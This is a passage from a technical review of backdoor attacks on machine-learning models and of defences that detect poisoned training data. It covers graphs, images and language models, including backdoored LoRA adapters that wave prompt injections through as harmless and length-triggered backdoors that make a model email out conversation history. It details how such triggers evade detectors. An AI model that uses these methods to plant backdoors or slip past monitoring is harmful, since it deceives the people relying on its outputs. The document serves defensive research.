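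The results show a smaller trade-off between attack success and stealth, but it remains. When Xiaobao Wang and colleagues trained the program without the two models that detect alterations, attack success on PROTEINS rose from 73.93% to 90.88%, but AUROC also rose, from 0.601 to 0.902. On AIDS, success rose from 94.76% to 99.46% and AUROC from 0.727 to 0.937. Giving more weight to stealth tended to lower both, although AUROC eventually levelled off. Larger triggers increased both.

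DPSBA's stealth also depends on the detector. On AIDS, OCGIN had an AUROC of 0.865 and SIGNET had 0.727. A third detector, GLocalKD, scored 0.315, which Xiaobao Wang and colleagues count as a failure to detect the attack. But an AUROC that far below 0.5 means that GLocalKD usually ranks poisoned graphs as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.685, so it could be of some use to a defender who knew to look for graphs that are too ordinary.

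Xiaobao Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of AIDS training graphs with the highest anomaly scores. The DPSBA attack then succeeded only slightly less often, even when this removed most of the poisoned graphs.

### Comparing graphs with a clean validation set

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, propose a defence that does use clean reference graphs. It starts with a model trained on the suspect data and runs GNNExplainer, a program meant to find the nodes and edges behind each of the model's predictions. Downer and colleagues found that these explanations often missed parts of the trigger or mixed them with harmless nodes.

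They therefore calculate seven signals for each graph. One measures how confident the model is when given only the explanation, and another measures how much its prediction depends on the explanation compared with the rest of the graph. A third measures how closely the explanation's nodes are connected. Two more measure how much the number of edges per node varies, one in the whole graph and the other in the explanation. The last two describe how GNNExplainer's error falls as it searches for an explanation, since a strong trigger should be easy to find.

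The defender calculates the same signals for clean validation graphs. A signal counts as positive if it falls below the 25th percentile or above the 75th percentile of the clean values, depending on which side Downer and colleagues expect poisoned graphs to fall. The method flags a graph if it has enough positive signals, and Downer and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold of two.

They poisoned 20% of the training data and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned graphs that the method catches with the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned, and is 1 at best. When two signals were required, the average F1 was 0.786 against random subgraphs and 0.707 against motifs. The best averages for a single dataset were 0.911 and 0.846, respectively. Motifs were harder to detect, probably because they have only three or four nodes, while the other triggers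 could have 12 or more. Scores were similar with 10% of the data poisoned.

These scores overstate the method's performance, because the graphs used for scoring seem to have contained far more than 20% poison. When the method requires all seven signals, it flags almost nothing, so its accuracy is close to the share of clean graphs. The reported accuracies therefore imply that about 58% of the graphs scored in the motif tests were poisoned. Flagging every graph would then give an F1 of about 0.73, slightly better than the method's 0.707. On random subgraphs, the method did better than flagging every graph, which would give an F1 of about 0.64.

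The averages also allow a rough estimate of the error rates. When it required two signals, the method caught about 62% of the graphs with motif triggers and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 20% of a training set were poisoned, more than half of the flagged graphs would be clean.

Downer and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which trains a program to add edges that GNNExplainer will consider unimportant while a stand-in model still learns the backdoor. With two signals required, the defence's average F1 fell to 0.723, from 0.786 for random subgraphs, but stayed above the score of about 0.63 that flagging every graph would achieve. The attack directly targeted only the explanation, so an attacker who also tried to keep the other signals within their normal ranges might do better.

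Like a support gap, the method compares suspect data with clean data, but it compares properties of individual graphs rather than how often a pattern occurs. Six of its seven signals require a trained model and an explanation, while the seventh, the variation in edges per node across the whole graph, comes from the data alone. Because most of its signals depend on the model, the method can respond to a common motif if the model relies on one particular copy, which a support count would miss. It does not identify the trigger, but a defender could look for it by mining the flagged graphs for unusually common subgraphs.

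It also needs far less reference data. Downer and colleagues used 50 clean graphs in their examples, and with 20 they obtained similar F1 scores against random subgraphs. With 1,000 training graphs and 50 reference graphs, the exact test would flag a motif absent from the reference set only once the training set held 105 copies, even if only eight motifs were tested.

### Must a working trigger be rare?

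For the simplest kind of trigger, the trade-off is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model gives the attacker's label whenever a graph contains a certain subgraph, and a share c of clean graphs contain it naturally. The attack always succeeds, but the model also gives that label to at least a share c of clean graphs. If it does so for no others, the difference between the two rates is 1 − c. The expected support gap is ε(1 − c), where ε is the poisoning rate, so

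support gap = ε × (attack success rate − false trigger rate)

If an attacker makes such a trigger common enough to hide, clean graphs will also activate the backdoor. The only other way to shrink the frequency gap is to poison less of the data.

However, a model can learn from the number of copies of a shape, their position or the types of their nodes, as well as from the shape's presence. A common motif can therefore work as a trigger, as one did on DBLP_v1. Such a trigger may be rare only under a more specific test, such as one for a common ring with an unusual combination of atoms. A defender who counts only the eight basic motifs can miss it.

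Triggered graphs must always differ from clean ones in some way, because the backdoored model responds to the difference. On AIDS, DPSBA made GCN give the target label to 94.76% of triggered graphs. The model's overall accuracy implies that it gave that label to at most about 5% of clean graphs from the other class. Some test must therefore separate the two groups by at least 90 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.95. SIGNET's AUROC of 0.727 therefore reflects a limit of that detector. Xiaobao Wang and colleagues offer a proof that any detector must do at least as well as such a bound, but the proof holds only for the best possible detector. The defender cannot simply use the backdoored model as that detector, because it also gives the target label to genuine members of the target class.

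The trade-off in the motif experiments therefore partly depends on which attacks and detectors researchers have tried. *BadImplant* (2026) notes that almost all attacks on graph classification so far replace part of a graph with a trigger subgraph, which destroys existing connections and adds new ones. An attack that only adds nodes and edges could leave different traces, but its trigger's support gap would still depend on which subgraphs the defender counts.

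## Images: triggers that are already common in clean data

In the graph experiments, the attackers inserted their triggers, so a defender who counts the right pattern will see its support rate rise. An attacker working with images can avoid this rise by choosing a pattern that many photographs already contain and changing only those photographs' labels.

### Why a trigger can look like a natural feature

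Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is one more feature of the data. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and left every label correct. The trained model then tended to classify other images with an added hat as cats. In a second example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

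These examples illustrate the argument but do not prove it. Suppose a defender has only a dataset in which many cats wear hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the photographers may have liked cats in hats, and the files could be identical either way. A detector that uses only those files must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. It can do better only by assuming something about the data or the attack that makes one explanation less likely.

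Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Some assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model, some that the trigger is small, and some that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones. Others assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in many examples. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it.

Having trusted reference data is another assumption of this kind. Cats in hats should be about as common in reference photographs from the same source if the photographers liked hats, and rarer there if an attacker added them. The argument therefore does not rule out detection by comparing support rates. But, as with natural triggers in code, the comparison can't find the tennis ball, because nobody planted it. It also can't distinguish hats added by an attacker from an innocent difference between the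 two sources.

### Relabelling images that already contain the pattern

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DAR ("Discover-and-Relabel"), an attack that creates no difference in how often the trigger occurs in training and test data. DAR describes each image by a small part of its content. The spatial version uses the 4 by 4 pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and the frequency version uses the image's coarsest variations in brightness and colour. DAR then finds a value that many images are close to, such as a certain shade in the corner, and sets a boundary around it that includes a chosen share of the images, for example 1%. It gives all of those images the target label without changing any pixels in the training data. To use the backdoor, the attacker gives an image the chosen corner or coarse pattern.

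DAR does not insert a pattern into any image, so it does not fit the formula for the support gap, ε(1 − c), which assumes that the attacker adds the pattern to images that mostly lack it. If 1% of the images fit the rule before the attack, 1% fit it afterwards, so the expected support gap between the poisoned data and similar clean data is zero at any poisoning rate. The trade-off calculated for graphs, where a common trigger could avoid detection only by becoming less selective, does not apply either, because it also assumes insertion.

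The table shows Lee and colleagues' results on ImageNet with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Without an attack, its accuracy on clean images was 69.76%.

| Version | Images relabelled | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 70.23% | 69.99% |
| Spatial | 3% | 99.24% | 68.70% |
| Spatial | 5% | 99.93% | 67.22% |
| Frequency | 1% | 99.68% | 69.77% |
| Frequency | 3% | 100% | 68.17% |
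| Frequency | 5% | 100% | 67.69% |

At 1%, the frequency version succeeded almost every time and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Higher rates reduced accuracy because clean images that fit the rule also activate the backdoor. On the larger ResNet50, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with the spatial version at 5% and by 2.1 points with the frequency version at 3%. If the model misclassified every clean image that fits the rule, and those images were otherwise of average difficulty, the losses would be 3.8 and 2.3 points, so the backdoor probably activates on most of these images. A defender who counted this model's predictions on clean photographs might find the target class in several per cent of them, instead of the usual 0.1%.

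Lee and colleagues chose common patterns because they wanted the backdoor to survive distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's outputs on clean images. Four conventional attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on the first model but less than 1% of the time on the second. DAR succeeded on the second model between 94.8% and 99.0% of the time, because ordinary photographs contain the pattern and the second model learned from the first one's responses to them.

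They also tested five methods that try to repair a backdoored model and two that try to reject triggered inputs. Against the frequency version on ResNet50, all five repairs left the success rate at 99.8% or higher. Of the two detectors, spectral signature made no difference, while STRIP reduced the success rate to 38.4%. STRIP blends other images into an input and checks whether the model's answer becomes less certain. On ResNet18, further training on clean images cut the success rate to 3.0% but lowered accuracy to 54.7%.

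The spatial version was easier to remove. CLP, which deletes parts of the network that react unusually strongly to small changes, eliminated it on both models. The accuracies reported after CLP are higher than those of the unattacked models, which is surprising because CLP only deletes parts of the network. None of the seven methods counts patterns or checks whether the training labels fit the images.

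### What the labels give away

The support gap is zero only if the pattern test ignores labels. The attack gives the same label to all images that fit the rule, which previously had many different labels. With 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images relabelled, the rule's label z-score would be over 1,000, so a defender who knew which pattern to count would easily detect the change.

Finding the pattern is much harder in images than in text. A word is either in a sentence or not, but an image feature such as the shade of a corner varies continuously, so the defender has to choose where to look, what value to look for and how close a match must be. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for these models, has 48,841 positions for a 4-by-4 patch. If a rule could be centred on the patch at any position in any training image, there would be about 63 billion candidate rules, not counting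 other patch sizes, other boundaries or coarse patterns.

As with word combinations, the main obstacle is the computation, because correcting for so many tests raises the required z-score only to about 7. Many natural associations, perhaps between blue corners and aircraft, would also exceed that threshold. A defender who suspects DAR could shorten the search by looking for the same dense clusters that the attack uses. But Lee and colleagues point out that other rules would also work if enough clean images fit them and the attacker can impose them on new images.

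The boundary also makes support rates unstable. Lee and colleagues measured how many images fit their rules after different kinds of simulated damage. The frequency rule covered 3% of the original images, 0.23% of images with added snow and 32.37% of images with added fog. If a defender's reference photographs came from a foggier place, the training rate could be 29 percentage points below the reference rate without any poisoning. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this gap would hide almost any attack.

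A simpler check is to count the labels. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. DAR adds 1% of the dataset, or roughly 12,800 images, to one class, making it about eleven times its normal size. Labelled reference data should reveal the excess even in a collection with uneven classes. To avoid detection, the attacker could spread the relabelling over many classes or relabel far fewer images, but the tests on the full ImageNet used a single target class and at least 1% of the data. The check is also useless to someone who receives only the trained model, and Lee and colleagues assume the attacker controls the whole training process.

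A defender can also check whether each label suits its image, without looking for a common pattern. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) did this for FLIP, an earlier attack that also changes only labels. FLIP relabels 3% of CIFAR-10 and succeeds 99.7% of the time when the attacker wants trucks classified as deer. For each image, Dey and Islam found the 20 most similar images and counted how many had a different label.

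The result depended on how they measured similarity. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546, hardly better than guessing, when they used the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. It was 0.967 when they used features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. A model trained on the poisoned labels learns to treat the relabelled dogs as cats, so its features are a poor way to check whether the labels are right.

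Good detection did not always make the retrained model safe. Dey and Islam's best method compares each image with the average image of every class. It removed the truck-to-deer backdoor after deleting 6% of the data, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs of classes. It was also the first method to fail against an attacker who knew about it. Dey and Islam did not test DAR, but a similar check might work on it because its relabelled images should still resemble their original classes.

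In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 of the 1,500 changed labels became "cat", so about 6,500 images are labelled as cats instead of the usual 5,000. This excess has a z-score of about 8 when compared with 10,000 clean test images, and the defender can detect it without image features.

Knowing a few poisoned examples would also make it easier to find the pattern. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, note that earlier defences assume the defender has between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images. They propose using a small set of images instead, some confirmed by experts as clean and others as poisoned. Their detector flags training images that resemble the confirmed poisoned images more than the confirmed clean ones. In CIFAR-10 attacks aimed at a single test image, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Those attacks altered images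 and left the labels correct, the opposite of DAR. Still, a defender with several confirmed DAR images could look for a feature they share, then count how often it occurs in the rest of the data.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. To measure the effect of a feature φ, they define g(k) as the model's average output on examples that contain φ when exactly k training examples contain it. Here "output" means how strongly the model favours an example's given label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the change produced by one more example:

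s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A picture of a rare dog breed should greatly affect how well the model recognises that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. Two features with the same support count can therefore differ greatly in strength.

The assumption follows partly from what a backdoor is. Without poisoned examples, the model should not give the attacker's answer, so g(0) is low. The attack works when all the poisoned examples are included, so g is high there, and the strength must be large somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that, at a chosen point in that range, the backdoor is stronger than any other feature with the same support count. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would then have no reason to single out the backdoor.

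To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each attack, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They used these models to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the model's output on every other image. Poisoned images strongly raise the output on one another, so the method searches for a group of images with unusually large effects on each other. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so a program starts from random groups, improves them by swapping images in and out, and repeats this 1,000 times for each group size. The images that appear most often in the resulting groups get the highest scores.

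They tested eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. The AUROC of the scores ranged from 0.744 to 0.955. In most cases they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the images and trained a new model. The original models correctly classified 10.7% to 75.6% of the triggered images, and the new models classified 83.1% to 85.1% correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. When the poisoning rate is 1.5%, at least 85% of the deleted images are clean, which explains some of this loss.

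Inverse self-paced learning, an older defence also based on how training examples affect the model, kept higher accuracy than the new method on clean images in all eight tests and did slightly better on triggered images in six. The new method had a clear advantage only in the last test, where it classified 84.7% of triggered images correctly, against 71.3% for inverse self-paced learning.

The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of those images were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate had an AUROC of 0.609, which rose to 0.993 when Khaddaj and colleagues trained the models on 30% of the data instead of 50%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to try several fractions without knowing which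 was right.

DAR might cause the same difficulty, since it relabels thousands of images and the model may saturate long before it has seen half of them. Training 100,000 models on ImageNet to find out would also take a huge amount of compute. But in principle, strength suits this attack better than a support gap, because strength depends on what the model learns from the images, not on how many there are.

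### Triggers that occur naturally

Any method for finding strong features will also find harmless ones. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for everyday objects in existing photographs that could serve as triggers. They built a network linking objects that appear together, then searched it for objects that often appear with many others. In ImageNet, these included jeans, doormats and chain-link fences, which appear with tigers, cougars and baseball players, among others. To build a dataset, they required each class to have at least 50 images with the trigger and 200 without it.

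They then relabelled the images that contained the chosen object. With Open Images, another public collection, the backdoored models gave the attacker's answer for 68% of the images with the trigger. Their accuracy on other images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. The attack is less reliable than DAR, but it needs no image editing, even to trigger the backdoor, because a person can do that by wearing jeans.

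Four existing defences did poorly. One identified the target label in 16% of the models. Two others found 4.0% and 9.7% of the poisoned images. Spectral signature found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

A support gap might have revealed the poisoning in these datasets. Wenger and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images, so the trigger object was probably more common there than in the source collection. But an attacker who relabelled the photographs in place, as DAR does, would leave the object's rate unchanged.

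Counting patterns separately for each label in the original ImageNet would probably link fences with zoo animals, so fences could raise false alarms in unaltered data, as "dull" could in film reviews.

Published tests give little information about how common such false alarms are. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and do not report how often clean ones raise an alarm. An exception is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests with both clean and backdoored models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine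 of the 12 rounds studied, and 1% to 3% in the other three.

These error rates are for detectors that examined trained models, not for counting patterns. Still, the training data seemed to matter in some rounds. In one round on text models, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same dataset, one of 11. Many misjudged models also had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted inputs to make a model more robust. The analysis did not establish whether either factor caused the errors.

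Reese and colleagues also tested whether clean models have weaknesses as serious as planted triggers. They used a program to design small patches that, when placed on a traffic sign, would cause errors in models that recognise signs. They set aside patches that had reproduced a planted trigger. The rest worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black or random patches usually did much worse than the designed ones. A strong, reliable effect is therefore some evidence of a planted trigger, though weaker natural triggers could still be dangerous.

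In another experiment, they applied the two-proportion z-test to a model's errors instead of a pattern's frequency. They compared the error rate of a satellite image classifier, which identifies types of site, on images with and without some property, such as the time of day or the region. For military facilities, the largest z-scores were −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for images from a band of five map zones. The model made fewer errors in both groups. They searched many time windows and regions for the largest difference, but scores this extreme would remain significant after correcting for 100,000 tests. A defender could use the same approach to check a pattern with no support gap if the reference images have reliable labels.

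### Formal limits on detection

Pichler and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a choice between two equally likely hypotheses. Either all N training examples come from a clean distribution, or each has a probability γ of coming from a different, poisoned one. A detector counts as reliable only if its average error stays below a chosen level α for every pair of distributions that the assumptions allow.

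They assume that the clean and poisoned distributions are far apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In terms of support, this is the largest difference between the rates at which poisoned and clean examples pass any pattern test, including tests that use the label. They calculate that the distance is at least 99.9 percentage points for real datasets, so an almost perfect test exists.

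Even then, a defender who does not know the poisoned distribution may need an impossibly large training set to detect the poison. For large datasets, their lower bound is approximately

N ≥ √( β|X| ln(1/(2α)) )

where |X| is the number of possible examples and β is 1 minus the assumed distance, here 0.001. For images of CIFAR-10's size and an average error of 10%, N would have to be at least 10^3697. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing in the worst case. Extra reference data do not help, because the result holds even for a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly.

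Suppose that all possible images are equally likely in clean data and that poisoned images come from a secret thousandth of them. The only sign of poisoning is that images repeat too often, but there are so many possible images that a dataset of realistic size contains no repeats. Testing whether an image belongs to the secret set would separate poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the defender has no way to find this test.

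Real photographs are far more regular than this, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. They also show how an attacker who knows the test can evade it. In a small example, the detector reduces each data point to a single number and compares the distribution of these numbers with that of clean data. The attacker shifts the poisoned points only in ways that leave the distribution of these numbers unchanged. With half of 150 points poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24. DAR defeats a support count similarly, by making changes that the count does not measure.

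An attacker who builds the model directly can do more. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to a defender who can inspect the whole model. This result limits what a defender can find by inspecting a model, but it does not cover a defender who has the training data.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough relative to the amount of data. Pattern tests easily meet this condition because they have only two possible results. Suppose 2% of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, and a pattern is in every poisoned example and no clean one. Their theorem guarantees a test with an average error of at most 0.02% for a defender who knows how often the pattern occurs in clean data. The guarantee applies only to patterns that the defender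 tests for, and only if poisoning changes how often they occur.

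## Triggers that differ between training and use

The calculations for words, code and graphs assumed that the pattern in the poisoned examples later activates the backdoor. An attacker can instead use a different trigger after training, in which case a count can still reveal the poisoning but may not show which inputs to block. In some attacks the trigger never occurs in the training data, so counting patterns there cannot find it.

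The trigger an attacker chooses to use after training affects a comparison between the training data and live inputs, because the training pattern may never appear in those inputs and the pattern the attacker uses may be missing from the training data. This choice does not affect a comparison between the training data and a trusted clean set.

### One training trigger and many variants

*Lilith* tests triggers that differ between training and use on image classifiers. The attacker poisons the training data with one faint pattern, called the anchor, and later uses variants that are not in the training data. To choose the variants, the attacker trains a stand-in model on separate data and keeps those whose internal representations in that model are similar to the anchor's.

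The paper measures how much the attack success rate falls when the attacker switches from the anchor to the variants. This trigger generalisation gap is the anchor's success rate minus the variants' average, or zero if the variants do better. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a ResNet-18 model, the anchor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the variants 97.1%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Across 75 combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate, with rates from 0.5% to 5%, the variants always succeeded at least 90.0% of the time, and the largest gap was 5.4 points.

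The gaps are small partly because the attacker keeps only variants likely to work. Random variants from the same restricted range succeeded 75.0% of the time, while those from outside it succeeded 10.1% of the time, about chance with ten classes. The backdoor therefore works only for patterns near the anchor.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the anchor's training count would be far above the exact test's threshold. It is harder to find a pattern test that recognises the anchor, because the triggers typically change each pixel by at most about a tenth of its range. The paper reports that several existing detectors did poorly, but none of them counted patterns.

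The anchor's count in live inputs would stay at zero throughout the attack. If 100 of 10,000 live images each contained a different variant of the anchor, each variant would have a count of one, and only a test for the whole neighbourhood around the anchor would find all 100. A defender who had found the anchor would have to guess how far that neighbourhood extends.

### A backdoor that generalised less than expected

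*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found narrower generalisation in language models. A LoRA adapter is a small file that adjusts an existing model for a particular task, and people share hundreds of thousands of them online. Lelle's adapters classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, attempts to slip unwanted instructions to a model. The trigger was a phrase citing a section of RFC 8472, an internet standards document, and it made the model classify an injection as harmless.

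Lelle expected the model to learn the general form of a technical citation, but it mainly learned "RFC" followed by a number. With 50 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, and 90% of the time when the section number was left out. Citations of other standards with the same structure, such as ISO and NIST documents, triggered it only 17% of the time. The model learned the RFC pattern less well from 20 poisoned examples, after which the exact phrase worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%.

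Another model, a backdoored Llama 3.2 1B, learned a different part of the same phrase. Prompts that began with "per", the first word of the trigger, activated the backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other openings.

Every poisoned example contains the whole phrase, so poisoning raises the training counts of "per", "RFC" and "section" together. A defender cannot tell from these counts which of the words the model relies on. In live inputs, an attacker who cites a different RFC leaves the original phrase's count at zero but raises the count of "RFC". An innocent prompt beginning with "per" could activate the backdoor in the Llama model. A defender who finds a suspicious phrase should therefore also count its parts and test each one on the model.

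The small dataset makes it hard to detect the trigger even from its count in the training data. With 25 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked every time in Lelle's first test. If the defender uses the 116 test prompts as clean reference data, the exact test gives a phrase absent from them a p-value of about 0.009. That is low enough to flag the phrase if the defender tests no more than five patterns. To flag it among 100,000 patterns, the defender would need about 440 clean prompts. Someone who only downloads the adapter usually has no training data in which to count patterns.

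Lelle's own detector adds phrases from a list to prompts and records how often the answer changes. When the list included RFC citations other than the trigger, it caught all 30 poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms on four clean ones. Without any RFC citations, it caught 25 or 26, depending on which score was used. A method that tests the model directly therefore also depends on choosing patterns similar to the trigger.

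### Weaker triggers in training, stronger ones in use

A trigger can also keep its shape but change in strength. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied properties such as the size and opacity of image triggers. Models usually responded to triggers stronger than those they were trained on, but often not to weaker ones. A model trained on CIFAR-10 images with a square patch at 30% opacity gave the attacker's answer for every image with a fully opaque patch. A model trained with the opaque patch did so for only 10.25% of images with the 30% version.

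Triggers that differed from those used in training did not always work. On a dataset of faces, a model trained on one kind of 8-pixel patch gave the attacker's answer 99.79% of the time with the same patch, but only 34.11% of the time when the patch was 24 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of very different sizes.

Training on a mix of trigger strengths makes the backdoor work across a wider range of strengths in use. In one test, a backdoor trained at the best single opacity succeeded only 10.61% of the time at the least favourable opacity in use. Training on a mixture of fully opaque and 10% opaque triggers raised this to 92.77%. A mismatch between training and use can also help the attacker avoid detection. Lowering the opacity in use from 100% to 70% cut the AUROC of Scale-Up, a detector that examines inputs, from 0.96 to 0.62.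 But attack success fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%.

The difficulty in counting patches is deciding how visible one must be for the pattern test to return 1. A test that recognises only clear patches would miss the faint ones in the training images. Once the attacker starts using the opaque patch, its live rate would exceed its training rate, so the support gap would be negative. A more sensitive test would find both versions but would also match harmless marks on clean images. In the review example, an invented word needed 120 copies to reach the z-test's threshold. With the same amounts of data, a patch would need about 670 copies if the more sensitive test also matched 5% of clean images.

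### Triggers that no training example contains

Hidden-trigger attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly changed correctly labelled images of the target class. The images still looked normal to a person, but the model's internal representations of them resembled those of another class's images with the trigger patch added, so the model learned to associate the patch with the target class. In one experiment, a patch covering less than 2% of the image reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%. The attack worked only when the victim fine-tuned an existing model.

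*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to models trained from scratch. The attack succeeded 85.27% of the time with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, and 24.71% of the time with 50.

The patch's support rate is zero in both the training data and a clean reference set. The patch would appear in live inputs only once the attacker began using it. The changes to the training images may leave other traces, but these changes differ from image to image, so a defender would need to test for a pattern they share.

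### Input length as the trigger

Some triggers are easy to count but unlikely to be on a defender's list. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when an input had a certain length in tokens. The trigger could be any length above a threshold, a range of lengths, or one exact length, and the text could be ordinary. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.43% of the time on average.

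A defence that removes unusual words reduced attack success only from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, mainly because deleting words pushed some inputs below the length threshold. Wen and colleagues write that statistical analysis of the data is largely ineffective with so few poisoned examples, but they did not test counting how many examples have each length.

Comparing input lengths in the training and test data could reveal a length trigger. Suppose an attacker adds poisoned examples that make up 5% of the training set, all above the length threshold, and 20% of clean inputs are also above it. Long inputs then make up 24% of the training set, a support gap of 4 percentage points. If the trigger is instead an exact length found in 1% of clean inputs, the gap is 4.95 points and the training rate is about six times the natural one. An attacker who could relabel existing long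 inputs instead of adding new ones would leave no gap, as in the label-only attack on images.

The exact-length trigger produces the clearest difference in frequency between training and test data, but it is also the least robust. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition but had normal labels, attack success was 78.12% for the exact length and 94.90% for the threshold. The threshold suits an attacker better because long inputs are common, which makes the trigger less conspicuous, and because clean examples that contradict the backdoor weaken it less.

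Counting patterns separately for each label could also reveal a length trigger. Suppose a training set contains 100 clean long inputs, a quarter of which have the target label, and 90 poisoned long inputs, all of which have it. Then 61% of the long inputs have the target label, compared with 25% of the whole dataset, which gives a z-score of about 11.

Adding length to the list of patterns only slightly raises the z-score required. Inputs of up to 1,000 tokens allow about half a million ranges of length, including exact lengths. Testing them all requires a z-score of about 5.2, compared with 4.9 for 100,000 patterns. However, the defender has to measure length as the model does, using the model's tokenizer and leaving out padding. When Wen and colleagues kept short inputs unchanged but doubled the distance between tokens in the position numbers given to the model, it gave the attacker's answer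 81.7% of the time, up from 24.2%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect.

The length threshold is also not sharp. In one attack with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model revealed its hidden instructions 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. A count of prompts at one exact length should therefore include nearby lengths too.

Input length also varies so much between clean datasets that the shift tolerance might have to be wide enough to hide an attack. In live inputs, ordinary users produce the trigger themselves. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write an email command containing the conversation history once a conversation grew long. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700. A count of live inputs would therefore include many that exceed the length threshold even though the attacker sent none of them.

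Adding length to the list of patterns after reading about this attack makes the comparison work again for this attack only. Other general properties, such as the number of turns in a conversation or the language of a prompt, would be just as easy to include in advance. But some triggers do not fit into a list of input patterns. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A defender could count combinations of strings by treating each conversation as one example. No test of input patterns can detect a fine-tuning trigger, because fine-tuning is not a property of any input.

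### Adding triggers with correct labels

Wen and colleagues also trained a backdoor that activated only when an input was long and began with "cf". To teach the model this rule, they included normally labeled inputs that met only one of the two conditions. In their first version, this raised the number of training examples with "cf" from 300 to 600. Such inputs can therefore raise a word's support rate while weakening its link with the attacker's label.

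Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, used this effect to evade detectors that look for a separate cluster of poisoned examples in a model's internal representations. They put the trigger on a set of images, gave some of them the attacker's label, and left the rest correctly labelled. Because the trigger alone didn't reliably predict the label, the model had to use the rest of the image as well, which made its representations of poisoned images more similar to those of clean ones.

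The table shows one of Qi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, in which 150 images with the trigger have the attacker's label and a varying number with the trigger are correctly labelled. They measured the attack success and the SPECTRE figures; SPECTRE is the strongest of the four detectors they tested. The other columns are calculations that assume clean images never contain the trigger, the pattern test finds every copy, and the reference set is 10,000 clean images.

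| Correctly labelled copies | Trigger's support rate | z-score of support gap | Label z-score | Poison caught by SPECTRE | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 5.5 | 36.7 | 67.3% | 89.0% |
| 150 | 0.6% | 7.8 | 23.1 | 6.9% | 76.5% |
| 300 | 0.9% | 9.5 | 16.5 | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| 450 | 1.2% | 11.0 | 12.2 | 0.0% | 56.5% |

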